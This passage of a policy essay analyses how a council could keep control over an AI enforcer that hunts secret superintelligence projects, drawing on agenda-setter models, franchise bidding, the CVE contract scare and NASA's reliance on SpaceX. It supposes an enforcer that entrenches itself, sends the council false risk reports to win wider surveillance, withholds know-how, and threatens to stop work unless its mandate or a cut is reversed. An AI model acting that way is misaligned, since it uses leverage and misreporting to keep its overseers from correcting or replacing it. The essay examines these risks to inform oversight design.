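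Romer and Rosenthal's own result does not require the symmetry. They proved that, as long as the fallback is below what the middle voter wants, lowering it never reduces the budget the setter can get passed and may increase it. If the fallback is already at or above what the middle voter wants, the setter cannot get a budget larger than the fallback. Their example is a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. If a new bridge is worth building, its best size under cost-benefit analysis does not depend on the state of the old one. But a department that controls the proposal can build a bigger bridge when the old one is more decrepit.

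A council facing an enforcer probably minds too little surveillance more than too much. Suppose it wants 10 units of surveillance and a lapse would leave it with zero. If it minds each missing unit three times as much as each surplus unit, a lapse is as bad as 30 surplus units, so it will accept anything up to 40 units to avoid one.

An AI enforcer could want more surveillance than the council does, even though it has no career or salary to advance. The model does not depend on selfishness. Romer and Rosenthal remark that a school superintendent may sincerely believe in the importance of schooling and therefore value each addition highly. An enforcer whose only task is to find secret superintelligence projects is in a similar position. Every extra sensor helps with the task, and nothing in the task counts against the sensor unless the designers gave the enforcer some concern for privacy.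 The narrow mandate that makes the enforcer seem safe could thus give it one-sided preferences about its own terms.

Real agenda setters vary in how far they use their power. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley (1987), in *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions*, studied 544 school districts in New York State in 1975–76. Officials in large districts seemed to push for the biggest budget they could get, while those in small districts proposed something closer to what the middle voter wanted. An enforcer could resemble the small-district officials if its makers succeeded in giving it the council's preferences. The size of the margin would then matter little, since the incumbent would not use it.

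### Expiry lowers the fallback to zero

In 1976 the United States Congress was considering a bill to give federal programmes fixed terms of at most five years, with each renewal following a review that started from a budget of zero. Supporters hoped to end programmes that were no longer useful. Romer and Rosenthal, going beyond their formal model, suggested that the bill might instead strengthen the agencies whose work nobody was willing to stop. Such an agency could propose a large budget and rely on the prospect of a zero budget to get it approved. They thought that a fallback budget above zero would control spending better, as long as the agencies kept the power to write the proposals.

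An enforcer's ten-year mandate works in the same way. Under Neyman's open-ended scheme, governments could refuse a request for wider surveillance and keep the existing arrangement. Under a fixed term, an incumbent that could attach the same request to its renewal would make the council choose between wider surveillance and a lapse, so refusing would be more dangerous than under the open-ended scheme.

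That is not a decisive argument against fixed terms. An enforcer without a fixed term would be hard to remove, and Romer and Rosenthal's warning applies only if the incumbent controls the proposal.

### Who would write the terms?

On paper, the council would set the terms, and an enforcer that obeyed its mandate would accept whatever the council wrote. If the members thought the incumbent was watching too many people, they would lower the limit, and the incumbent would keep to it. The setter's formula would then not apply, and the tolerance margin would matter only for misconduct that broke or evaded the terms.

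The council would probably ask the incumbent for a first draft, or at least for comments. A limit on surveillance has to specify which sensors may be used, in which laboratories and how often, and after a few terms the incumbent may be the only party that knows what each detail does. Members short of time will change little in a technical annex of several thousand pages. If the council receives it a week before the mandate expires, it can in effect only accept or reject the draft, whatever the treaty provides.

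Even a council that wrote every word itself could lose much of its advantage through poor information. Some evidence comes from Oregon, where voters decided school budgets under rules much like those in the model. *If at First You Don't Succeed* (Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal, 1982) estimated how spending responded to state grants. Voters seemed largely unaware of these grants, and school officials were able to exploit that. The grants were part of the fallback, because a district would still have received them after a failed vote. Voters who did not know about them therefore thought that rejecting the budget would leave the schools poorer than it really would. In the simple formula, if the true fallback is 8 but the voter believes it is 5, the most she will accept rises from 12 to 15.

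A council that overestimated the danger of a lapse would make the same mistake on a larger scale. The incumbent's information can also change what the council wants. Suppose the members intend to set surveillance at 10, but the incumbent reports that it would miss one dangerous project in twenty at that level and only one in two hundred at 16, so they choose 16. This is good advice if the report is accurate, but the members have no way to tell whether it is, and a false report would get the incumbent the terms it wants without its having to propose them.

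Lupia (1992) modelled referendums in which some participants have better information than others, and looked for conditions under which voters can still get what most of them want. The model assumes that credible endorsements exist and that voters know more about the status quo than about the new proposal. The second assumption is reasonable for a town voting on a new law, but the council is familiar with the incumbent's continued service, and the fallback is a lapse that nobody has lived through. That makes endorsements more important. An outside body with its own sources and known interests could tell the members whether the incumbent's figures were plausible, if it were able to check them.

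The incumbent's power also depends on the voting rule. In the school model, the setter needs only half the votes. If renewal requires consensus, the terms have to satisfy the state that fears a lapse least. Suppose all the states want a surveillance level of 10, and most regard a lapse as equivalent to zero, but one has such good intelligence services of its own that it regards a lapse as equivalent to 8. That state will accept no more than 12, so the incumbent cannot get the 20 that the others would accept. Consensus therefore shifts some of the incumbent's power over the terms to the least frightened state, which could demand favours from the rest in return for its vote.

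### Oregon's safety net

The setter model's prediction can be tested because some places have changed the fallback without changing who makes the proposals, as Oregon did in 1987.

Until then, an Oregon district could raise a certain amount in taxes without asking its voters, based on what it had spent in 1916, increased by 6% for every year since. Districts that had spent a lot in 1916 had a comfortable fallback seventy years later. In many others, the fallback was zero or too low to run the schools. Voters in these districts could reject a budget and vote again, up to a limit the state set. Ladha and colleagues counted 111 districts that held budget elections in 1971. The budget passed at the first attempt in 69, at the second in 25, at the third in 13 and at the fourth in 4.

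Voters in 42 of the 111 districts were therefore willing to reject a particular proposal, but all 111 eventually passed a budget. At other times, votes failed in some districts and the schools closed for several months. These closures were rare, but they showed parents that the danger was real. The council could copy the voters' tactic of rejecting a draft and waiting for another if it started early enough to vote several times before the mandate expired.

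Ladha and colleagues also built a threshold into their estimates. They assumed that once the fallback is too small to keep the schools open, its exact size makes no difference, because a district with half the money it needs still has to close its schools. Something similar probably holds for enforcement. If a stopgap system can watch only half the world's large computing sites, a determined group would build at the unwatched ones, so the council may have almost no more freedom to refuse than it would with no stopgap at all.

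From 1987 to 1990, Oregon had what officials called a safety net. If voters rejected a district's budget, the district could still spend at least as much as in the previous year, not adjusted for inflation. In *The twilight of the setter*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017) revisited the theory by comparing elections held under the safety net with earlier ones. They found that the safety net sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for relatively large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

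This is better evidence than a comparison between districts with high and low fallbacks in a single year. A district that spent little in 1916 may differ from its neighbours in many ways that also affect what it spends today, whereas a rule change lets us compare the same districts under both fallbacks. But other things in Oregon may also have changed in the late 1980s, and the safety net lasted only four years. The finding is also about elected boards and superintendents who want money. The voters' side of the bargain is the part most likely to apply to the enforcer, because people who can say no without disaster do not have to accept terms they dislike, whether a person or an AI wrote them.

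The council could not simply copy Oregon's rule. If a failed vote left the previous term's arrangement in force, the incumbent could no longer use the expiry date to win wider surveillance, but the council could no longer dismiss it by voting no. The council could partly solve this by voting first on new terms, with the old ones staying in force if it rejects them, and then separately on whether the mandate continues. If the second vote failed, the mandate would still lapse, and making that lapse less dangerous requires a successor or a rehearsed handover.

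### A contract renewed on the last evening

Security teams around the world use a catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which gives every publicly known software flaw its own number. Without these numbers, a company's scanner, its supplier's warning and its government's alert might identify the same flaw in three different ways. The MITRE Corporation, an American non-profit, runs the catalogue under a contract with the US government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

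On Tuesday 15 April 2025, many in the industry learned from a MITRE vice-president's letter that the contract would expire the next day and that the government apparently did not intend to renew it. The contract was worth $57.8 million, according to The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE for 11 months*. MITRE said that if the contract lapsed, no new flaws would enter the catalogue and the website would eventually close, although the old records would stay available elsewhere. That evening CISA used an option in the contract to extend it by eleven months.

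CISA denies that it ever meant to stop sponsoring the CVE Program. In *Statement from Matt Hartman on the CVE Program*, its acting cybersecurity chief blames a contract administration problem, not a lack of money, and says the agency solved it before any lapse. If so, the episode shows that a service can come within hours of a lapse even when nobody wants one, but not what happens when a sponsor tries to dismiss an indispensable supplier. A council whose mandate expires by default runs the same risk if its delegates quarrel over procedure or a government changes shortly before the deadline.

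The sponsor also made its dependence plain. The day after the extension, a CISA representative told the CVE Board (2025), which advises the programme, that the catalogue was "an absolutely essential tool". This was no doubt true, and it reassured worried users. But a buyer who says this to a supplier also reveals that a threat to leave would be empty.

Later events partly fit the setter model. By March 2026, CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract so that it was no longer due to expire that spring, according to CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026). Unnamed sources told the magazine that the programme had moved from the discretionary part of CISA's budget to a protected line. MITRE, the incumbent, kept the work on terms that look safer for it, but those terms are secret. At a January meeting, a member of the CVE Board (2026) asked again to see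 the contract, and MITRE's staff again replied that they could not provide it. Outsiders cannot see what MITRE gained or conceded, so they cannot conclude that it used the scare to extract anything. CISA and the catalogue's users may have wanted stable funding too.

The scare also prompted people to prepare alternatives. Several board members announced a CVE Foundation, which they had been planning for a year, to move the programme out of a single government's control. The European Union's cybersecurity agency launched its own system for identifying flaws, and the security firm VulnCheck reserved blocks of CVE numbers so that numbering could continue during an interruption. But once the money was safe, the foundation began to reconsider its next steps. Pete Allor, one of its founders, told CSO Online that there was little point in fighting the existing programme if one could steer it. Interest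 in a replacement seems to have risen and fallen with the fear of a lapse, so a replacement may not be ready when it is needed.

In June 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a plan in Congress to write CISA's role into law through the annual defence bill. Later that month a House committee cleared an amendment on the programme for debate, according to the security company runZero. Officials replied that rigid rules could make it harder for the programme to adapt, as *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in August. *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) describes a new CISA plan to improve the quality of the records and how the programme is run. The work has also grown. MITRE and its partners had published more than 67,000 entries by mid-September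 2026, and forecasters expected 96,000 by the end of the year, partly because AI now finds flaws so quickly. An interruption would do more harm as users come to rely on more entries.

A lapse in the CVE catalogue would have been a nuisance that grew worse over weeks, and the old records would have survived. The sponsor still renewed before the end of the first day. A council that feared a superintelligence in hostile hands would be under far more pressure to renew.

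### Why the incumbent would not believe a vow to refuse

The obvious remedy is for the council to announce in advance what it will not tolerate. Suppose it vows at the start of a term to dismiss the incumbent if its conduct falls below 80 on the scale used earlier. The successor is the untried one, so refusing is worth −5. The incumbent's conduct then falls to 50.

By the time of the vote, the council cannot undo the misconduct. If conduct continues at the same level, renewing is worth 50 and refusing is worth −5, so keeping the vow would leave the council 55 worse off. The incumbent can work this out at the start of the term. It will therefore expect the council to refuse only if renewal is worth less than −5, and announcing a threshold of 80 changes nothing. Romer and Rosenthal make a similar point about voters, who cannot simply hold out for the budget they want when the setter offers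 no competing proposal.

With the practised successor, refusing is worth 94, so the council would dismiss an incumbent whose conduct had fallen to 80, with or without a vow to do so. The members might still use a vow to tell the incumbent which conduct they consider serious, but the incumbent believes it because they have the successor.

A good objection to this reasoning is that the council votes more than once, and keeping its word may get it better service for many later terms. Suppose it refuses, gets −5 in the changeover term, and then has a successor worth 100 in every later term. After two terms, refusing has yielded a total of 95, compared with 100 from keeping the incumbent at 50 per term. After three terms, the totals are 195 and 150. A patient council would therefore refuse even with an untried successor, and the one-term margin of 105 overstates how much it would tolerate. Later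 enforcers would also have seen the council keep its word.

Refusing is dangerous at once and comes out ahead only after more than twenty years, when few delegates would still be in office to take the credit. Each council could also reason that the next one might dismiss the incumbent, perhaps when a better successor was available. If there is no successor at all, patience does not help, because the danger of the lapse continues in every term until someone builds one.

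The founders might instead take the decision away from the council by having the treaty end the mandate automatically if an independent inspector finds a serious breach. When there is no successor, wrongly dismissing a well-behaved incumbent loses 605, so an inspector who made that mistake in one term out of a hundred would cause an average loss of about 6 a term. That would be acceptable if the clause kept the incumbent honest.

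But the states that wrote the clause can also suspend it. Getting every major power to agree to amend a treaty is normally hard, but it would be much easier just before a lapse that all of them feared. An incumbent that foresaw this would discount the clause as it discounted the vow. The founders could prevent a suspension only by building an enforcer that stopped work after a finding of breach even if every government asked it to continue. That would make the clause believable, but it would also force the world through a dangerous lapse when everyone knew the inspector was wrong.

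A smaller *q* has neither drawback. It makes the vow believable by making it less dangerous to keep, and it makes a mistaken dismissal survivable. Having a practised successor instead of an untried one requires teaching another system to do the incumbent's work, which is possible only if someone other than the incumbent knows how that work is done.

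## How does knowledge come to exist only inside the incumbent?

A council could start with several systems fit to be its enforcer and find ten years later that only one can do the job. This can happen without anybody intending it, because only the system that wins the mandate learns from the work, while the human agencies that once did the policing gradually lose their experts.

### Equal at the first award, unequal at renewal

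Economists met the same problem while arguing about natural monopolies such as gas, water and cable television. Harold Demsetz and Richard Posner proposed that instead of regulating a monopoly, a city could auction it to the company offering the best terms. Posner wanted short franchises, so that a new auction would discipline the company every few years. Williamson (1976) replied in *Franchise Bidding for Natural Monopolies* that economists had to distinguish activities where such methods work fairly well from those where some form of regulation is unavoidable.

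Williamson's *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985) gives a fuller account, in which the outcome depends on whether the winner makes durable investments that are worth far more in this contract than anywhere else. Demsetz's example was a firm that makes car licence plates. Its presses can probably stamp other things, and a rival can adapt its own presses cheaply, so the firm keeps the contract only while it matches what others offer. A cable company, by contrast, has to build a network and learn to run it. Once it has, competition among many bidders gives way to negotiation between two parties who would both lose by separating. Williamson calls this change the fundamental transformation.

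An open competition at the founding is therefore weak evidence that the council will have a choice later. Neeman and Orosel's rival firms could discipline an incumbent because they had the same technology and could serve equally well, whereas an enforcer's rivals might be its equals only at the founding.

One reply is that bidders will foresee the advantage and offer better terms at the first auction to get it. Williamson found this unsatisfactory, partly because a company that bids below cost is gambling on terms that the city has yet to set. But the reply does suggest that the founders should put any demand for full records in the first mandate, because they have the most to bargain with while several candidates are still equal. By the first renewal, the council would be making the same demand of a system that it could no longer easily do without.

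### Buying the plant does not buy the know-how

Posner expected the loser of an auction to sell its plant to the winner at original cost less depreciation. Williamson doubted that this would go smoothly. A company can inflate the original cost by buying from a friendly supplier or by recording ordinary wages as construction costs, and depreciation is notoriously hard to define. A Los Angeles ordinance set out an elaborate procedure that let the city buy a utility's property when the franchise expired, at a price set by three arbitrators, one chosen by the city, one by the company and the third by the first two.

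A council could avoid these quarrels by owning the data centres and sensors from the start. Much of that hardware would also be closer to Demsetz's presses than to a cable network, since chips that run one AI system can generally run another. But Williamson saw another obstacle in what workers learn on the job, which he said Demsetz and Posner had not mentioned. Experienced workers know the quirks of machines that look standard, and they have found shortcuts that suit one operation. They have also adjusted to one another and developed codes and channels of communication that outsiders do not share. A buyer does not acquire any of this by buying the buildings.

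A cable company's employees hold this knowledge, and a new owner can try to hire them. Williamson expected the old owner to have an advantage even then, because employees often rely on informal understandings with their employer about job security and promotion. They would want a detailed contract or a higher wage before they trusted the new one in the same way.

The council does not even have that option, because the enforcer is both management and workforce. The council could keep the experienced staff only by keeping the incumbent. Owning the hardware would let the council stop the incumbent from working, but it would not let the council continue the work without the incumbent.

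### What an enforcer would know after ten years

The council's enforcer would build up at least five things that a newcomer would lack. The table divides each into what the incumbent could write down, what another system would get only from a copy of the incumbent, and what outsiders would struggle to check.

| What the incumbent has | Could write down | Passes only with a copy | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|---|
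| Access keys | Every key and what it opens | Nothing | Whether the list is complete |
| Code it wrote | The code and its tests | Reasons it never recorded | Whether a flaw or backdoor remains |
| Detection methods | Explicit rules and past cases | Pattern recognition in its weights | How many projects it missed |
| Models of each state | Files on past conduct | The judgement that turns a file into a forecast | What a state would do during a lapse |
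| Working relations | Letters and agreements | Its manner with particular officials | Whether they would trust a successor |

Keys are the easiest of these to transfer, but a successor that cannot log in to the sensors cannot start at all. The council can test a key by using it, but only if it knows the key exists.

Detection methods are much harder to test. Suppose the incumbent has found 40 secret projects in ten years. The council could give a candidate the same raw data and count how many of the 40 it finds. If the candidate finds 38 and flags five other sites, inspectors can visit the five. But nobody knows whether there were 40 projects or 60, so a candidate with exactly the same blind spots as the incumbent would get a perfect score.

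Some of what the council would lose by replacing the enforcer is useful. Williamson thought that business relations built on personal trust survive more stress and adapt more easily, partly because the people involved may refuse to exploit the letter of a contract against its spirit. If a defence ministry has learned over ten years that the enforcer's warnings are accurate, it may act on one within the hour, but it might take much longer to act on the same warning from a new enforcer.

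Other knowledge would stay inside the incumbent because the founders wanted it there. A group that knows how the enforcer finds hidden data centres can build one it will miss. If 200 officials know the method and each has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it each year, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 87 per cent. With five officials, it is about 5 per cent. The council would have good reason to tell few officials, but five might be too few to train a successor, or even to notice that their description of the method was out of date.

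### Who gains from writing it down?

Laffont and Tirole (1987), in *Repeated Auctions of Incentive Contracts, Investment and Bidding Parity*, turned Williamson's argument into a model with two periods. A regulator hires one firm in the first period and may replace it in the second. Some of what the incumbent learns would help any firm that took over, and the rest would help only the incumbent. In one version, if the incumbent's effort in the first period is *e*, learning lowers its own later costs by

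(*a* + *b*)*e*

but lowers a successor's costs by only *ae*. The share of the know-how that can pass to a successor is therefore *a*/(*a* + *b*). If *e* is 10, *a* is 1 and *b* is 2, the incumbent's costs fall by 30 and the successor's by 10. A newcomer would need to be 20 units cheaper by its own ability just to draw level.

An incumbent that may lose the contract has a reason to neglect knowledge that others could use, because a successor might get the benefit. Laffont and Tirole find that the regulator can counter this by favouring the incumbent at renewal, since a firm that feels safer invests more in such knowledge. This remedy would be awkward for a council that already cannot replace its incumbent. However, they also find that a regulator who can observe the investment directly should favour neither firm. A council that could check the incumbent's records as they grew would not have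 to favour it at renewal to get it to keep them.

In the model, however, know-how that only the incumbent can use is one reason to favour the newcomer, because the regulator can then control the newcomer's costs more efficiently. Even so, Laffont and Tirole are fairly pessimistic about replacing incumbents when large investments are at stake.

An AI enforcer that does not care about staying in office has no motive to keep a successor ignorant, but it might still write little down, because its only task is to find secret projects and writing a manual for its successor does not help with that. The founders would have to make record-keeping part of the task. Deliberately withholding knowledge would be a different and worse problem.

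### The people who used to do the work

The founders could have continued with human policing, and in the early years the council could probably return to it. That option gets worse with time because the inspectors retire or move to other jobs, and governments stop paying to train new ones.

A system can be hard to switch off because it acts faster than people can respond, hides what it is doing, runs on many machines at once, defends itself or spreads copies of itself. Founders could try to limit each of these in the design. Dependence is harder to design away because it grows when the system works well. It also gives particular people a stake in keeping the system on. If companies needed the enforcer's approval before they could train a large model, they would lobby their governments before every vote against letting its mandate lapse, whatever they thought of the enforcer.

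Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation does not by itself permanently disempower people, because they may keep the right to decide, the means to replace a system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Replacing a system depends partly on human skill, and there is some evidence about how quickly skill fades.

*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) brings together several such studies. In one, by Budzyn and colleagues (2025), 19 experienced doctors spent 12 weeks using AI to help spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. When they worked without the AI again, their detection rate was 21 per cent lower than before. This is a relative fall, so a doctor who used to find adenomas in 30 out of 100 patients would now find them in about 24. The group was small, and the result does not show whether the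 loss would deepen with longer use or disappear after a month of ordinary practice.

In another study, Bastani and colleagues gave students unrestricted use of GPT-4 for four 90-minute sessions. The students then scored 17 per cent lower than other students on an exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers caused no such decline. This suggests that human analysts would keep more of their skill if the enforcer pointed them to evidence and left the verdict to them.

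According to Park and colleagues, airline pilots kept most of their manual flying skill but got worse at the thinking that automation had taken over. Casner and Schooler found that 38 per cent of the pilots they studied failed basic tests of situational awareness. Similarly, former inspectors might remember how to search a building but no longer know how to choose which building to search.

Park and colleagues cite Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 article *Ironies of Automation*, which named this problem. People who supervise an automatic system must take over when it fails, often when the work is hardest, but automation leaves them without the practice they need to do so. The council's inspectors could lose their skills this way, but even those who kept every skill they had in the first year could be outmatched in the thirtieth, because the people hiding projects would have learned new tricks.

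### A model of lost skill

Park and colleagues also built a mathematical model of how people lose skills to AI. It has two changing quantities, each between 0 and 1. *H* is human capability, and *D* is delegation, the share of tasks that people hand to AI. Capability changes according to

d*H*/d*t* = α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*

The part before the minus sign is learning. People learn at a rate α, but only from the share of tasks they still do themselves, 1 − *D*. They learn slowly when they know almost nothing and again when they approach mastery. The small number ε, set at 0.01, allows a complete beginner to make some progress. The part after the minus sign is forgetting, which happens at a rate β and increases with delegation. Delegation changes according to

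d*D*/d*t* = γ(*K* − *H*)(1 − *D*)*D* + δ*D*(1 − *D*)*D̄*

*K* is the AI's capability. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are, and γ measures how strongly they respond. They also imitate one another, and δ measures how strongly the average level of delegation, *D̄*, influences each person. The two equations can produce a spiral in which people delegate, lose skill, fall further behind the AI and delegate more.

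Park and colleagues simulated 100 people for 200 steps, 50 times at each level of *K*, to see where the spiral takes hold. When *K* was below 0.80, human capability stayed above 0.80. Capability ended at 0.594 when *K* was 0.85, at 0.162 for 0.90 and at 0.045 for 0.95. They place a critical threshold at about 0.85 and call the collapse the enrichment paradox, after an ecological result in which a richer food supply destabilises predator and prey populations.

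The threshold is the weakest part of the work. It is the steepest point on a simulated curve, and the equations alone don't imply it. Without random noise, people who start fully skilled and delegate nothing stay that way at every *K* below 1. The outcome also depends on where people start. The simulated people start with a capability of about 0.8, so a threshold slightly above 0.8 may partly reflect that choice. Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis. By their measure, which divides an AI's test scores by those of human experts, GPT-4 averaged 0.86 over four tests in March 2023, with medicine well above the threshold and coding well below it. If the threshold is real, medicine has been past it for more than three years, and researchers could start looking for the collapse there.

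The data behind the forgetting rates are thin. Park and colleagues estimated the rate, β, in four fields from one observation each. Almost any falling curve can pass through a single point, so the fit does not favour this model over others. For the bowel doctors, the calculation is −ln(1 − 0.21)/12, or about 0.02 a week. For pilots, they treated a 38 per cent failure rate as a 38 per cent loss of skill. They had better data on school mathematics, with 102 results from 15 countries, but they accept that scores may have fallen for reasons unrelated to technology. The scores also fell slowly, which is poor evidence for a sudden collapse.

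Their claim that a society might need centuries to recover does not follow from their equation. The supplement gives about 2,000 units as the time to climb from zero to half of full capability, while another passage gives recovery times of 28 to 78. With the supplement's values (α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01) and no delegation, the equation gives about 92. If β is also 0.05, people who delegate everything lose 99 per cent of a skill in about the same time, so recovery need not be much slower than loss. It could still be far too slow for the council, whose inspectors would be relearning their trade during the lapse.

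### How much practice would keep human policing alive?

The location of the threshold hardly matters for an enforcer that far outperforms people, since it would be beyond any threshold in the model. The delegation equation doesn't fit well either, because states would hand over the policing by treaty and not through many separate decisions. In effect, the council chooses *D*. If *D* stays fixed and we ignore ε, capability settles at

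*H* = 1 − (β/α) × *D*/(1 − *D*)

or at zero if that number is negative. If people still do a fifth of the work, *D*/(1 − *D*) is 4. They then keep half of their capability only if they learn eight times as fast as they forget. If they learn only four times as fast, they keep almost none.

Park and colleagues' simulations are a little more encouraging. With *K* at 0.90, requiring people to do a fifth of their tasks without AI raised their eventual capability from 0.159 to 0.305. They report this as preserving 92 per cent more capability than with no such requirement, but the result is still below 0.5, the level they treat as the threshold for resilience. Only a 40 per cent requirement crossed that threshold, at 0.528. Random breakdowns also helped. Capability was 0.346 when the AI was unavailable a quarter of the time, compared with 0.127 when it never failed.

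A council could hardly give 40 per cent of the world's data centres to human inspectors who might miss a superintelligence project, or switch the enforcer off one day in four. But it could have human analysts study the same cases as the incumbent and commit to a verdict before seeing its answer. The model excludes this option because it assigns each task to either a person or the AI. Having both do the work would cost money but leave no site unwatched, and it would show the council, case by case, how far its own people had fallen behind.

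### Can the council copy what the incumbent knows?

An AI enforcer's knowledge may be easier to preserve than a human's. When a senior inspector retires, much of what she knows goes with her. An AI system can log its inputs, actions and messages from the first day, and a copy of its weights preserves what is stored in them. The council could also question a copy at length without interrupting the enforcer's work.

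A successor could even learn skills that nobody has put into words. If the incumbent judges ten million satellite images, another system can train on those verdicts until it gives similar ones. Human agencies have no comparable method, so they rely on manuals and on apprenticeships that take years.

Copying would also help with some of the know-how that Williamson described, because a copy would know the same shortcuts and equipment quirks as the original. Private codes are a harder problem, because an enforcer that runs as thousands of copies might develop a shorthand among them that people cannot read. The founders could require the copies to use plain language, though this would be somewhat slower.

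Saved versions could undo some kinds of drift. Suppose the council keeps the weights from the end of each year and discovers in the ninth year that the incumbent began misusing its surveillance in the sixth. The council could restart the version from the fifth year and give it the logs since then. The restarted version would lack some recent skill, but probably much less than a new system would. This works only if the council can tell when the change began and the fault was not there from the beginning. Somebody would also have to guard every saved version against theft.

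How much copying helps therefore depends on why the council wants a replacement. If a fire has destroyed the incumbent's data centre, a copy is almost all the council needs. If the council no longer trusts the incumbent's judgement, a recent copy is no better, because it has the same judgement, and a system trained on the incumbent's verdicts may have picked up some of it. A system that the council trusts for independent reasons would have to check the incumbent's keys and code before it could use them safely, and would have to relearn much of what else the incumbent knows. An AI incumbent's knowledge is probably easier to preserve than a human agency's, but harder to separate from the incumbent.

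Complete logs would narrow that gap if people could use them. The council could keep them in escrow so that the incumbent could not alter them later. But if the enforcer wrote a million pages a day and the council employed 500 analysts who each read 200 pages a day, they would read only a tenth of the logs. They would need an AI system to read the rest, and the one best able to explain the logs would be the incumbent.

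## When does dependence on an enforcer become hostage-taking?

Dependence on an enforcer becomes hostage-taking when someone uses it to extract a concession, by putting enforcement at risk or letting the council believe it is at risk. By its third term, the council may need the enforcer's help even to read the enforcer's own logs. That need alone does not make the council a hostage, because the incumbent may have asked for nothing and done nothing to become indispensable. The table describes four situations a council could face.

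| Case | What has happened |
|---|---|
| Unintended dependence | The only rival developer has gone bankrupt and the human inspectors have retired. The incumbent had no part in either. |
| Cultivated dependence | The council asks how to spend a larger budget, and the incumbent recommends sensors whose signals only it can interpret. |
| Unspoken threat | The council cuts surveillance, and detection then slows in the states that voted for the cut. The incumbent does not comment. |
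| Open threat | The incumbent announces that it will stop work tonight, two years before its mandate ends, unless the council reverses the cut. |

The council may be equally unable to refuse renewal in all four cases, but the differences between them matter when it looks for a remedy. Better training might produce an enforcer that never makes threats, but it would not bring back a bankrupt rival. Unintended dependence can also turn into an open threat within an afternoon, as NASA discovered in 2025.

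### Two suppliers, one working spacecraft

After the last Space Shuttle flight in 2011, NASA had to buy seats to the International Space Station from Russia, at a price that eventually reached $90 million each. In 2014 it hired both Boeing and SpaceX to build crew spacecraft. *Next Crewed Boeing Starliner Flight Not Until 2028* (Smith, 2026) reports that NASA wanted two suppliers from the start, for redundancy and competition. SpaceX's Crew Dragon began flying astronauts in 2020.

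Boeing's Starliner has carried only one crew. In June 2024 it took Butch Wilmore and Sunita Williams to the station for a planned ten days. On the way, helium leaked from the propulsion system and five thrusters failed. NASA decided that the capsule was not safe enough to bring them home, so it landed empty three months later. The astronauts returned in a Crew Dragon after 286 days (Spaceflight Now, *NASA plans unpiloted Starliner test flight at end of year*, 2026). NASA had paid for two suppliers but ended up depending on SpaceX alone, which nobody had planned.

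On 5 June 2025, President Trump quarrelled on social media with Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, and threatened to cut the government's contracts with Musk's companies. Musk replied that SpaceX would begin decommissioning its Dragon capsule immediately. It was unclear how serious he was, and he withdrew the threat a few hours later, according to PBS's *Musk backs off threat to decommission Dragon space capsule* (2025). Carrying it out would have left NASA dependent on Russia again, according to the headline of the Associated Press's *Musk's threat to decommission Dragon space capsule would leave NASA dependent* (2025).

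The government then examined whether it could carry out its threat. The White House told the Defense Department and NASA to gather details of their SpaceX contracts, part of a total of about $22 billion, according to Reuters' *White House reviews SpaceX contracts as Trump-Musk feud simmers, sources say*. On 9 June, an official at the government's central purchasing agency asked departments to list each contract's value and any viable alternatives, according to *Trump officials reviewed SpaceX contracts, found most too critical to cut* (2025). Officials concluded that most of the contracts were too important to cut, and Semafor's *SpaceX keeps NASA key contracts following Trump spat* (2025) repeated this finding. SpaceX could therefore learn from the press that the government had looked for contracts to cut and found few.

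More than a year later, NASA still has only one working American crew ship. In September 2026 it bought three more missions from SpaceX for $946 million, bringing the company's total to 17, according to The News International's *SpaceX secures three new NASA crew flights* (2026). That is about $79 million a seat if all four seats are filled, and the price includes some cargo. Russia eventually charged more than this, so there is no obvious sign that SpaceX has exploited its position.

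Ten days after the award became public, NASA (2026) announced that it would add crewed Starliner missions and certify a new rocket for the capsule. An uncrewed test flight should come first, and *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* (Emily B, 2026) gives January 2027 as the date. NASA and Boeing hope to fly a crew in mid-2028, fourteen years after the original contracts. The space station is due to retire in 2030, but SpaceX plans to phase out Dragon, so NASA also wants Starliner for the commercial stations that may follow.

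NASA had some protection that the council would lack. Russia was an unattractive fallback, but it had a working spacecraft, and a few months without crew flights would not have been a catastrophe. SpaceX also stood to lose a great deal of revenue. An enforcer has no revenue to lose, and the council might have no fallback.

### The person behind the enforcer

The threat to withdraw Dragon came from the man who controlled the company that flies it. Likewise, an enforcer's developer, its operator or the state that hosts its data centres could hold the council hostage even if the enforcer itself behaved perfectly. If only the developer knew how to repair the enforcer, it might ask governments to drop a competition case. A host state might say during a trade dispute that it could no longer guarantee the data centres' electricity supply.

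Such people have interests unrelated to secret superintelligence projects, so their demands could be about anything. A council that tested only the enforcer's values would miss this danger. The council could reduce a host state's hold by spreading the data centres across several states. If five states each hosted 30 per cent of the computing power that the enforcer needs, any one could leave and the enforcer would still have 120 per cent of what it needs. Spreading the data centres would not reduce the hold of a developer whose software runs in all five states.

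Someone who commanded the enforcer could do something worse than switch it off. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", the belief that the first party to build sufficiently advanced AI could easily neutralise its opponents' defences. The doctrine assumes that the operators can keep such an AI under control. If that is right, a host state that secretly controlled the enforcer would not need to bargain with the council at all. But if the operators cannot control it, the council has to worry about the enforcer's own goals.

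### Investments that only the incumbent can run

A system could protect its mandate without threatening anyone, by using the council's own money to make itself harder to replace. Shleifer and Vishny (1989), in *Management Entrenchment*, explain how company managers do this. In their examples, a secretary designs a filing system that nobody else can work out, and a plant manager is always in the middle of a project that only he can complete.

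Their main example is the head of a cash-rich railway who is the best person available to run one. The shareholders might do better if he paid them a dividend, but he upgrades the track instead. The more money the company has in railways, the more it would lose by replacing him with someone worse at running them.

In the model, an investment of size *I* adds *aB*(*I*) to the company's profits, where *a* is the manager's ability and *B* rises ever more slowly as *I* grows. The money is gone once the manager has spent it, so a board that is thinking of replacing him compares only what he and a successor would earn from the investment. The gap between them is

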